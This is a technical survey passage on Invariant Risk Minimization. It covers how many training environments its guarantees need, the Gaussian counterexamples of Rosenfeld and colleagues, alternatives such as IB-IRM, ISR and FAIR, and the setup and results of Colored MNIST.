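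Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the condition as more than $2d$ environments, which is enough for any rank. For a 28 by 28 image, the condition requires more than 1,568 environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that the bound depends on the number of observed inputs. Even if an image reflects only a few underlying factors, the theorem requires a number of environments on the order of its pixel count.

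### Success with fewer environments

For Example 1, the bound is 3, so the theorem requires four environments, although two are enough. Adding environments of the same kind would not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because at a predictor $aX_1$, the vector $q_e$ is $s(a - 1, a - 2)$, which points in the same direction for every $s$. The vectors therefore span only one dimension, and general position of degree 1 requires two.

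Two environments are enough because their two penalty equations force the weight on the effect to zero, and the same happens in larger problems. (This extension is not in the 2019 paper.) Suppose there are many causes and $k$ effects, the causes and the label's noise have variances proportional to $s$, and the noise in each effect has variance 1. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty then has the form

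$$g_s = 2\left[s \cdot (\ldots) + b_1^2 + \cdots + b_k^2\right]$$

where $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are the weights on the effects. If $g_s$ is zero for two values of $s$, the sum of squares must be zero, so every $b_j$ is zero. Two environments thus eliminate any number of effects at once. Many combinations of weights on the causes still have zero penalty, but the risk term selects the best of them, which is the regression on the causes.

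Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on regressions of this type, with ten causes and ten effects. They drew 1,000 samples from three environments with $e$ = 0.2, 2 and 5, where $e$ sets the scale of the noise, and used the environment with $e = 5$ to choose $\lambda$. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight set-ups:

- The model saw either the original inputs or a rotated mixture of them.
- The data either had no hidden common cause or had a ten-dimensional one.
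- Either the label's noise variance changed between environments while that of the effects stayed at 1, or the reverse. (The paper's names for these two cases, homoskedastic and heteroskedastic, appear to be swapped.)

*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports the squared error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. IRM gave the most accurate estimates in all eight set-ups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables as causes, so it had small errors on the effects but large errors on the causes.

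The experiment used three environments, but Theorem 9 would require 13 for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10. The hidden common cause also violates the theorem's assumption that the noise is independent of the causes. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it does not test the theorem. All eight set-ups are also variants of Example 1, and in half of them the variances change in a way that makes the effects easy to eliminate.

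Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic. They suspect two environments are enough when only the causal representation can give the same expected label in both, but they leave open which problems have this property.

### Limits of the guarantee

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the IRM objective is unconnected to the rank of $\Phi$. It rewards low risk and a shared optimal classifier, and IRMv1 trains only the predictor $v$. The highest possible rank can still be computed after training. By Theorem 4, a suitable $\Phi$ must discard the gradients from all environments, so this rank is $d$ minus the number of dimensions that the gradients span. With ten inputs and eight environments in general position, Theorem 9 covers a predictor with zero penalty only if its eight gradients span at most five dimensions, which IRMv1 does not encourage.

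Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that the theorem gives a sufficient number of environments but no lower bound, so someone with three hospitals and thousands of inputs can't use it to tell whether three hospitals are too few. For a classification model, they proved a sharper count of the environments needed, with a matching lower bound.

The theorem also assumes exact expectations, which would require unlimited data. Two environments that are almost identical can satisfy general position, but with a finite sample their differences may be too small to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that small deviations from the model should cause only small errors, because IRM depends smoothly on the covariances, but they give no rate.

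Later work on related linear models supplies rates. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study Gaussian data in which $k$ of $d$ dimensions are invariant and the environments differ only in how the label affects the rest. They measure the diversity of the environments with a number $\gamma$ (unrelated to the weights in Theorem 9). If the environments differ in every spurious direction, the critical sample size per environment is proportional to

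$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Well below this size, no method can reliably find the invariant dimensions. Halving the differences between environments quadruples the data needed, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. Their sufficient condition for identifying the invariant dimensions requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, which is 6 for ten inputs with five invariant dimensions. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a limited number of directions.

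Computation is a separate obstacle, as it is in the search for invariant subsets of variables. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but no polynomial-time method can do so if their assumption about the hardness of sparse recovery holds. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) gives a linear regression estimator with the optimal statistical rate under a nearly minimal diversity condition, but computing it is also inefficient.

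The theorem does not cover neural networks. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom from a nonlinear $\Phi$, but they report that they could not formulate a nonlinear general position condition and prove that it almost always holds. Arjovsky's *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) contains a nonlinear theorem, but it assumes general position without showing that typical environments satisfy it. The required number of environments also grows with the number of parameters, so a bound of this kind has no practical use for a network with a million parameters.

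### Six linear tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* tested several methods on three problems and on a rotated version of each. One problem is the ten-input regression based on Example 1, and the other two are classification problems. The first of these is the numerical version of cows and camels. In the second, five invariant inputs separate the classes by a small margin, while five spurious inputs separate them by a large margin in a direction that changes between environments.

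The comparison included two other methods that use environments. ANDMask updates a weight only if the gradients from most environments agree on its sign. Inter-environmental Gradient Alignment (IGA) penalizes differences between the gradients. These are the test errors averaged over three environments, as mean squared error for the regression and as error rates for the other problems:

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | ANDMask | IGA | Oracle |
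|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Regression, rotated | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Small margin, rotated | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle on the regression, but no method did on any other task. IRMv1 also did well on the regression when the number of effects increased, as expected from the sum-of-squares argument.

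On cows and camels, IRMv1 did no better than a rule that uses only the background. The backgrounds are shuffled in the test data, so the probabilities in the set-up imply that such a rule would misclassify 43%, 50% and 42% of examples in the three environments, which are exactly IRMv1's error rates.

Ahuja and colleagues explain why the invariance constraint helps little here. In their simplified version, an animal feature with two values determines the label completely, and a background feature usually agrees with it. Any linear classifier that gives the animal more weight than the background makes no training errors, so by error rate it is optimal in every environment, even if it gives the background some weight. Adding environments never rules out these classifiers, whereas in Theorem 9 each new environment removes a degree of freedom. In the actual test, the weak animal signal is a further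 obstacle.

More environments helped on the small-margin problem. With three environments and five spurious inputs, a single boundary based only on the spurious inputs can separate the classes in every environment. With about six environments, no such boundary exists, and both IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the best possible error. Rotating the inputs did not affect IRMv1 but made ANDMask fail, probably because ANDMask checks agreement one weight at a time.

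Model selection may have made the results worse than necessary. Each method was run with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the reported results come from the setting that did best on validation data with the same spurious correlations as the training data. This favors settings that exploit those correlations, including small values of $\lambda$.

### A restatement from 2026

Fokoué (2026) makes a much broader claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. He states in Proposition 3.2 that, given sufficiently diverse environments, any solution to the IRM problem yields a representation that is a sufficient statistic for the causal features. For the proof, he cites "Theorem 1" of Arjovsky and colleagues, and work by Peters and colleagues. The 2019 paper has no Theorem 1, and its closest result, Theorem 9, does not support the proposition.

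The proposition does not require linearity, even though Arjovsky and colleagues said they could not prove a nonlinear version. It also drops the conditions on the rank of $\Phi$ and the number of environments, and replaces general position with the requirement that the environments "span the do-distribution", meaning the distributions that interventions can produce. He does not say how many environments this takes. In his example, a pneumonia detector is trained on X-rays from two hospitals, and he says IRM would identify anatomy as causal and image resolution as spurious. Theorem 9 applies only to linear models, and would require hundreds of hospitals for an image of only 784 pixels.

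*What Environment Invariance Identifies* shows that "sufficient diversity" is too vague even when the variables are known, because it combines two requirements, either of which can fail while the other holds. Predictions based on effects of the label must be unstable across the training environments, and so must predictions that omit a direct cause. If an effect has the same relation to the label in every training environment, for example, IRM's penalty does not rule it out, and using it lowers the risk term.

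The proposition's conclusion is also too strong if "sufficient" means that the representation preserves all the information in the causal features. Suppose the label is the sum of two causes plus noise. A representation that outputs only this sum solves the IRM problem, because the same classifier is optimal on it in every environment and keeping the two causes separate would not reduce the risk. The individual causes cannot be recovered from their sum, so Theorem 9 identifies only the predictor.

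None of Fokoué's simulations trains a model with IRM, so they do not fill the gap. In the two with changing environments, the causal predictor receives the correct feature or the confounding variable in advance. He also lists the number of environments that IRM needs as an open problem.

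## A Gaussian model: how many environments are enough

Theorem 9 gives a sufficient number of environments for linear regression, but it does not show how IRM behaves with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied that case in a classification model simple enough to solve exactly. With linear representations, IRM needs about as many environments as there are environmental features. With fewer, its optimum relies on features that can cause errors in a new environment. For nonlinear representations, they constructed a predictor that has almost no penalty during training but fails in new environments. Other methods can solve versions of the same model with far fewer environments, sometimes only two, under stronger assumptions.

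### The model

The label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Given the label, two groups of features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The learner sees only an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ is the same function in every environment and always maps different features to different inputs. In the cows and camels example, $z_c$ could describe the animal and $z_e$ the landscape, and $f$ could turn the scene into a photograph.

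In this model, the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the features. The best weight on each feature is twice its mean (for $y = 1$) divided by its variance. The optimal invariant predictor uses all of $z_c$ and none of $z_e$, with the weights and intercept

$$\beta_c = \frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad \beta_0 = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A predictor that uses only $z_c$ has the same risk in every environment, seen or unseen, because $z_c$ and $y$ have the same joint distribution everywhere. A predictor that also uses $z_e$ can have lower training risk, but its risk may differ between environments.

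Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data in each environment, so any failure must come from the objective, not sampling error. Real problems are harder because both the environments and the examples in each are limited, which is why Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice.

### A wrong feature with the right weight

Suppose first that $f$ is linear, so a linear representation can extract any combination of the features. Theorem 5.1 shows that with more than $d_e$ training environments, and under mild conditions on their means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier does not use $z_e$. It also shows that with $d_e$ environments or fewer, whose means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses $z_e$ and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. Corollary 5.2 combines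 these results to show that the optimal invariant predictor is the IRM optimum if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments.

The second part rests on a construction. Look for a direction $p$ of length 1 among the environmental features, and a positive number $\tilde\mu$, such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment } e$$

The single feature $p^\top z_e$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Both change between environments, but their ratio does not, so the best weight on this feature is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment. A representation that outputs $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and it has a lower risk than $z_c$ alone because $p^\top z_e$ adds information about the label. Each environment adds one linear equation for the $d_e$ entries of $p$, so a solution exists as long as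 there are at most $d_e$ environments.

Here is a small instance, with numbers that are not from the paper. Both classes are equally common. There is one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, and there are two environmental features. The first environment has $\mu_1 = (2, 1)$ and variance 2, and the second has $\mu_2 = (1, 3)$ and variance 3. The direction $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $p^\top\mu_1 = 2$ and $p^\top\mu_2 = 3$, so $\tilde\mu = 1$ and the best weight on $p^\top z_e$ is 2 in both environments. The table shows the error rates of three predictors in these environments and in copies of them with the environmental means reversed:

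| Features used | First | Second | First, reversed | Second, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_c$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ | 4.2% | 2.3% | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| $p^\top z_e$ only | 7.9% | 4.2% | 92.1% | 95.8% |

All three satisfy the IRM constraint in training, and the second has a lower IRM objective than the first. A more flexible classifier would not help, because the exact probability of the label given $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ is the same in both training environments. This failure is therefore separate from the weakness of IRMv1 that comes from the gap between IRM and its linear version.

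The last row is an instance of Theorem 5.3. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, some predictor satisfies the constraint using only environmental features. It has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}$$

provided the classes are not too unbalanced. The left side measures how well $p^\top z_e$ separates the classes, and the right side does the same for $z_c$. In the example, the left side is 1.41 and 1.73, against 1 on the right. The theorem matters because the IRM optimum could otherwise have been a near miss, with only a trace of the environmental features in it.

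Each new environment adds an equation that restricts $p$ further, so $\tilde\mu$ shrinks and the false feature gradually weakens. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated this with environmental means drawn at random around a shared center. When the environmental variance was 1, $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ was close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$, where $E$ is the number of environments. The purely environmental predictor typically outperformed the invariant predictor until $E$ reached about $d_e - d_c$. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, this is about 90 environments.

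The same idea defeats some alternatives to IRM. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences between the environments' risks, so it would penalize the predictors in the second and third rows of the table. But $p$ can also be chosen so that $p^\top\mu_e$ is proportional to $\sigma_e$ instead of $\sigma_e^2$. In the example, this gives $p \approx (0.77, 0.63)$. The resulting predictor uses only environmental features and has an error of 6.1% in both environments, so the REx penalty on these error rates is zero.

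### The threshold is one environment higher

The number of environments required here depends on the number of hidden environmental features, $d_e$, rather than on the number of inputs, as in Theorem 9. If a 28 by 28 pixel image depends on 20 such features, the requirement falls from hundreds of environments to a little over 20. But nobody knows $d_e$ for real photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect it to be much larger than the number of invariant features, and they expect that number to exceed the number of environments.

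The first part of the theorem also needs a small correction. One of its "mild conditions" requires a ratio computed from the means and variances to differ between at least two environments. With exactly $d_e + 1$ environments, there is only one linear relation among the means, and the ratio is the same for every environment. The condition then fails, so the proof covers only $d_e + 2$ or more environments.

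The gap is real, as a case with one environmental feature shows. Let its mean be 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, with variances of 1 and 4, and let the invariant feature again have mean 1 and variance 1. There are two environments, one more than $d_e$. Now take the single feature

$$\Phi = z_c + 0.281\,z_e$$

Its best weight is 2.374 in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. Its error rates are 10.9% and 8.7%, compared with 15.9% for $z_c$ alone, and its logistic risk is also lower. The IRM optimum therefore uses $z_e$, contrary to Corollary 5.2. Unlike the earlier trick, this one blends the invariant and environmental features into a single number, so the classifier can't weight them separately. One more environment would typically rule out such blends.

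Rosenfeld and colleagues found the threshold in roughly the predicted place in an experiment. They drew data from the model with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the environmental ones allowed almost perfect accuracy as long as the correlations held. When they reversed the environmental means at test time, IRM usually did about as badly as ERM if it had been trained on up to six environments. With seven or more, it did much better and came close to the optimal invariant predictor.

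In some runs, IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the false solution is then a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss. This explanation would also fit the success with seven environments, where false solutions can still exist but are isolated. Training was also unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues report five runs with one combination of $\lambda$ and learning rate, which they chose because it performed reasonably in all five.

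### Nonlinear representations

Theorem 6.1 shows that counting degrees of freedom, as the linear theorems do, fails when $f$ and the representation can be nonlinear. Its counterexample is a representation that behaves one way near the training data and another way everywhere else.

Around the center of each class in each training environment, $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, draw a ball of squared radius $\epsilon\sigma_e^2 d_e$, with $\epsilon$ greater than 1. Then define

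$$\Phi_\epsilon(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ lies in one of the balls} \\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and put on top of it the classifier that ERM would choose for all the features. Inside the balls, the result is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it is the ERM predictor.

In many dimensions, almost all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its center, roughly $\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$. The balls are slightly larger than that, so they contain nearly all the training data. The fraction outside is at most

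$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

With $d_e = 100$, a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 2$, the samples lie about 10 from their center, the balls have a radius of 14.1, and at most about four samples in a million fall outside. With $d_e = 1{,}000$, the fraction outside is at most about $10^{-54}$.

Only samples outside the balls contribute to the gradient in the IRM penalty, because the environmental part of the representation is zero inside them. The penalty is therefore of order $p_\epsilon^2$ times a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the size of the means. The ERM predictor has a lower risk on the training distribution, so using it for the few samples outside the balls can reduce the total risk slightly. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the penalized objective will often be lower for this combined predictor than for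 the truly invariant one. The combined predictor's penalty is not exactly zero, so the argument applies to the penalized objective at a finite $\lambda$ and not to the exact IRM constraint.

Suppose the center of a new environment is 17 from each training center. Its samples lie about $\sqrt{17^2 + 10^2} \approx 20$ from those centers, well outside the balls, so nearly all of them get the ERM prediction. The published bound is much weaker because its proof overstates the variance along a single direction by a factor of $d_e$. With five training environments, the bound guarantees ERM behavior on about 95% of samples only at a distance of 34. The error only loosens the bound, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

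Under further assumptions, the error rate in the new environment exceeds 97.5%, apart from a small correction. The training environments must be similar enough for the ERM classifier to work reasonably well in each. The new center must be a sufficiently large negative combination of the training centers and must be far from all the balls. The last condition excludes the simplest case, an exact reversal of one training environment. The balls surround both $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so the reversed environment's samples fall inside them, where the constructed predictor correctly ignores $z_e$.

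The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but the optimal invariant predictor also exists, with a penalty of exactly zero, and the theorem does not show which one gradient descent would find. The bad predictor has to recover the hidden features, locate the centers of the training environments and switch abruptly at the edge of each ball, and nobody has shown that an ordinary network learns anything like this. Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in this setting is therefore stronger than what the theorem establishes.

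In a dataset of 50,000 images, a region that contains four samples in a million is usually empty, so neither the risk nor the penalty constrains predictions there. Those predictions depend on the network's architecture, starting weights and optimizer. The same is true for ERM and any other method that evaluates a predictor only on the training distribution. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee based on a small IRM penalty, but it is not evidence of how often trained networks fail.

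### Overlapping supports and the information bottleneck

In the Gaussian model, the environmental features contain information about the label that the invariant features $z_c$ lack. Ahuja and colleagues call such invariant features partially informative. They argue that in most datasets labeled by people, the invariant features are fully informative. A person who labels a clear photograph of a cow looks at the animal, and the landscape adds no further information about the label. A blurred photograph is an exception, because the person may rely on the landscape instead.

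When the invariant features are fully informative, the set of values they can take, called their support, matters more than the number of environments. Ahuja and colleagues study linear classification in which the label depends on which side of a boundary the invariant features lie, possibly with some random label errors. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the invariant features in the training data are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary. If a new environment may contain invariant features from inside the gap, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error, because many other boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify examples that fall between them and the true boundary differently.

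Even if the invariant features keep to their old range, new values of the spurious features can cause failure. Take the two-feature version of cows and camels described earlier, in which the animal determines the label, and let both features be 0 or 1. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the animal, 0.5 on the background and a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors on any combination of these values. If the background takes the value 2 in a new environment, however, the total reaches 1 even when the animal feature is 0, and the classifier is wrong. By Theorem 3, both ERM and IRM solve the problem when all combinations of feature values also occur in training, and both fail when the spurious features can take new values. (These results use the error rate as the loss.)

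The positive result of Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on complete overlap, as Ahuja and colleagues point out. The Gaussian model satisfies this condition automatically, since a Gaussian feature can take any value in any environment. Theorem 6.1 suggests that the condition may help little in practice, because its construction fails in regions that are possible under the training distribution but almost never occur.

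To deal with new spurious values, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favors representations that keep as little information as possible while still predicting the label well. Suppose the background agrees with the animal 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps either feature alone has 1 bit. Of the two 1-bit representations, only the animal feature predicts the label without error, so the bottleneck selects it.

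The bottleneck alone can also fail. In another of their examples, the label depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant features agree, and a single spurious feature predicts it more accurately. Since the spurious feature is also simpler, only the invariance constraint rules it out. Their combined method, IB-IRM, uses both principles. In practice, it adds a third term to IRMv1, proportional to the variance of the network's output. Variance replaces entropy because it is easier to compute and sets an upper limit on the entropy of a continuous variable.

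IB-IRM provably handles new spurious values in the fully informative case if the training environments leave a gap around the boundary and the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise (Theorem 4). IB-ERM, which has the bottleneck but no invariance penalty, also succeeds in this case. For partially informative regression, IB-IRM and IRM both succeed under the same conditions as Theorem 9. The bottleneck therefore removes one cause of failure but doesn't reduce the number of environments that regression needs.

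The linear tests from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* give a mixed picture. These are the average error rates in the comparison by Ahuja and colleagues:

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Cows and camels, rotated | 3 | 45% | 0% | 45% | 6% |
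| Cows and camels, rotated | 6 | 46% | 2% | 46% | 45% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

On cows and camels, a problem with fully informative features, IB-ERM nearly eliminated the errors. With six environments, IB-IRM lost almost all of the gain that IB-ERM kept, although the theory covers both methods. On the small-margin problem with six environments, the invariance penalty mattered more. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the kind of problem is unclear, since it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee for both kinds. In these tests, following that advice on cows and camels with six environments would have produced more errors than using IB-ERM. They attribute a similar shortfall on an image dataset to the choice of hyperparameters, which may also explain this one.

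Part of the bottleneck's advantage is speed. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on plain ERM eventually removes the weight on the background, but very slowly. For one case with 90% agreement, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that IB-ERM reduces the background's weight to at most 0.1% of the animal's, while ERM run for the same time leaves it at at least 9%.

### Matching means and covariances

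IRM uses only the relation between features and label. In the Gaussian model, the distribution of $z_c$ within each class is also the same in every environment, and methods that exploit this need fewer environments than IRM does.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two short algorithms for recovering the invariant features. The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of one class in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only because of the environmental features. The algorithm finds the directions in which the averages differ, discards them and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs $d_e + 1$ environments to find every environmental direction.

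By the corrected count, ISR-Mean needs one environment fewer than IRM, although Wang and colleagues present the two requirements as equal. In the case with a single environmental feature, the class averages of $(z_c, z_e)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. They differ only along $z_e$, so ISR-Mean finds the right answer where the IRM optimum is wrong. It also avoids IRM's difficult optimization, because it uses only a standard matrix decomposition and a convex training problem.

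The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances and needs only two environments with different environmental variances. In the example with $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, the three features have within-class variances of 1, 2 and 2 in the first environment and 1, 3 and 3 in the second. The differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the zero identifies the invariant feature. This still works if a fixed linear function has mixed the features, because the matrix of differences still has a direction in which it is zero.

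Two environments are enough here only because the model gives all environmental features the same variance, so a change in $\sigma_e^2$ affects every environmental direction. If the variances went from 1, 2 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3, the second feature would be mistaken for an invariant one. For the same reason, the sample-size result of Zhou and colleagues requires differences in every spurious direction. With finite data, ISR-Cov also works poorly when the two variances are close, because noise hides the gap between zero and non-zero values. Wang and colleagues therefore combine several pairs of environments in their experiments.

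With five invariant and five environmental features, their tests matched the theory. ISR-Mean reached the oracle's error once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov did so with two, though only on problems whose variances differed. They also applied the algorithms to the last hidden layer of trained networks, which the theorems do not cover. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds correlate with the type of bird, ISR-Cov raised an ERM network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 82.5%. It made almost no difference for a network trained to minimize the loss on the worst group (90.8% and 91.0%).

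Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed, because each class has its own average in each environment. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $d_e/k + 1$ environments are enough for a problem with $k$ classes. For 100 environmental features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The regression version of their method needs $d_e + 1$ environments.

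Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption of equal variances. In their model, each environment has its own covariance matrix for the environmental features, which can be arbitrary apart from an added random part. IRM does not benefit from this extra variety. With at most $d_e$ environments and linearly independent means, there is still a direction $u$ among the environmental features with

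$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e \quad \text{in every training environment}$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix. The best weight on $u^\top z_e$ is then 2 everywhere. Each environment's equation describes an ellipsoid that passes through the origin, like the ellipses in Example 1. Chen and colleagues prove that such ellipsoids almost always meet in at least one other point, and that point is the false solution.

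Their own method works in rounds. In each round, it takes a new group of environments and looks for the largest set of directions in which the within-class covariances match across the group. An environmental direction may match by accident in one group but is unlikely to do so in the next. Each round at least halves the number of environmental directions that remain, so 1,000 of them take about ten rounds and a million take about 20. The total number of environments grows with the logarithm of $d_e$. In a simulation with three invariant and 32 environmental features, and between three and 15 environments, the method had the highest test accuracy of those compared, including IRM and ERM.

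Chen and colleagues say a simple algorithm could solve their model with a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle. The guarantee for their preferred method is limited to linear data, and the method requires the number of invariant features in advance. It also chooses features without regard to how well they predict the label. Chen and colleagues expected this to fail on images of digits, so for that experiment they matched features inside a network while training it on the labels.

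Unlike IRM, all these methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment, or at least the same means or covariances. If the cows in one country are larger than in another, but a given body shape is equally good evidence of a cow in both, IRM can keep body shape as a feature, while the matching methods may discard it. The matching methods therefore need fewer environments partly because they solve an easier problem.

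### Guarantees for nonlinear relations

The false feature $p^\top z_e$ is a tuned mixture of environmental features. A representation that can only keep or drop whole variables cannot form such a mixture. In the example, the best weight for the first environmental feature falls from 2 to 0.67 between the two environments, and the best weight for the second rises from 1 to 2. Because both weights change, two environments would be enough to reject any selection that includes either feature.

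Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, turn this restriction into a guarantee for nonlinear regression. Their method, FAIR, trains a predictor together with a set of on-off switches for the input variables. A second network for each environment looks for any pattern in the prediction errors that the selected variables can explain. When that network does its job perfectly, the penalty becomes

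$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g(X^e) - \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X_S^e]\right)^2\right]$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $X_S$ stands for the variables it uses. The penalty compares the whole prediction with the best possible one in each environment, while IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling would help.

FAIR can recover the invariant variables and their nonlinear relation to the label with as few as two environments. This requires that any selection containing variables that bias the prediction behave differently across the environments. FAIR's error shrinks with the amount of data at the same rate as if the invariant variables had been known from the start. Like invariant causal prediction, FAIR does not apply directly to photographs.

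Two environments are also not always enough for the condition to hold. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples with two input variables in which two selections are invariant across the first two environments, and adding a third environment leaves only one. Its method assigns a probability to each selection. With two environments, it splits the probability between the two candidates, so the user can see that the data do not determine which one is correct.

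*Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that on the order of $\log d$ environments are enough to recover $d$ hidden variables and the causal graph connecting them. Each environment is an intervention on several variables, and the learner does not need to know which ones. A logarithm is plausible because ten environments allow 1,024 different patterns of "changed here, unchanged there", enough to tell about a thousand variables apart. No method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor, since on the order of $\log d$ interventions are necessary even when all the variables are observed and the targets are known. The result is about recovering a causal model under its own assumptions about how the variables generate the data, so it does not lower the number of environments that the IRM objective needs in the Gaussian model.

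## Colored MNIST: the experiment that made the case for IRM

In 2019, the evidence that IRM works with neural networks came from a single image task, Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST digits. Color predicts the label well in training, but the relationship reverses in the test. A small network trained with ERM scored far below chance in the test, while one trained with IRM came within about six points of a network that never saw color. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by looking at the test environment, and some modest changes to the task shrink or remove IRM's advantage.

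### How the task works

Each image goes through three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. With probability 0.25, the label flips. The network has to predict the resulting final label.
3. The color follows the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but switches to the other color with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test.

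Each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

The digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, so shape is the invariant feature. Shape doesn't show which labels were flipped, so a predictor that ignores color can't do better than 75%. Color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment.

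On the pooled training data, color therefore predicts the label correctly for 85% of images and shape for 75%, so ERM favors color for the same reason that it favors the background in the cows and camels example. The most accurate rule for these data always follows color, and its accuracy falls from 85% in training to 10% in the test.

### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues report the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs. The last two rows give the accuracy that perfect color-only and shape-only rules would have:

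| Predictor | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grayscale images (oracle) | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Color only | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than 85%, the most that any rule could achieve on new images from the same two environments. The network must therefore have memorized some of the training labels.

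IRM did not completely remove the network's reliance on color. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 points for the grayscale network. The IRM network's training and test accuracies imply that it was right on about 72% of images whose color matched the label and 66% of the others.

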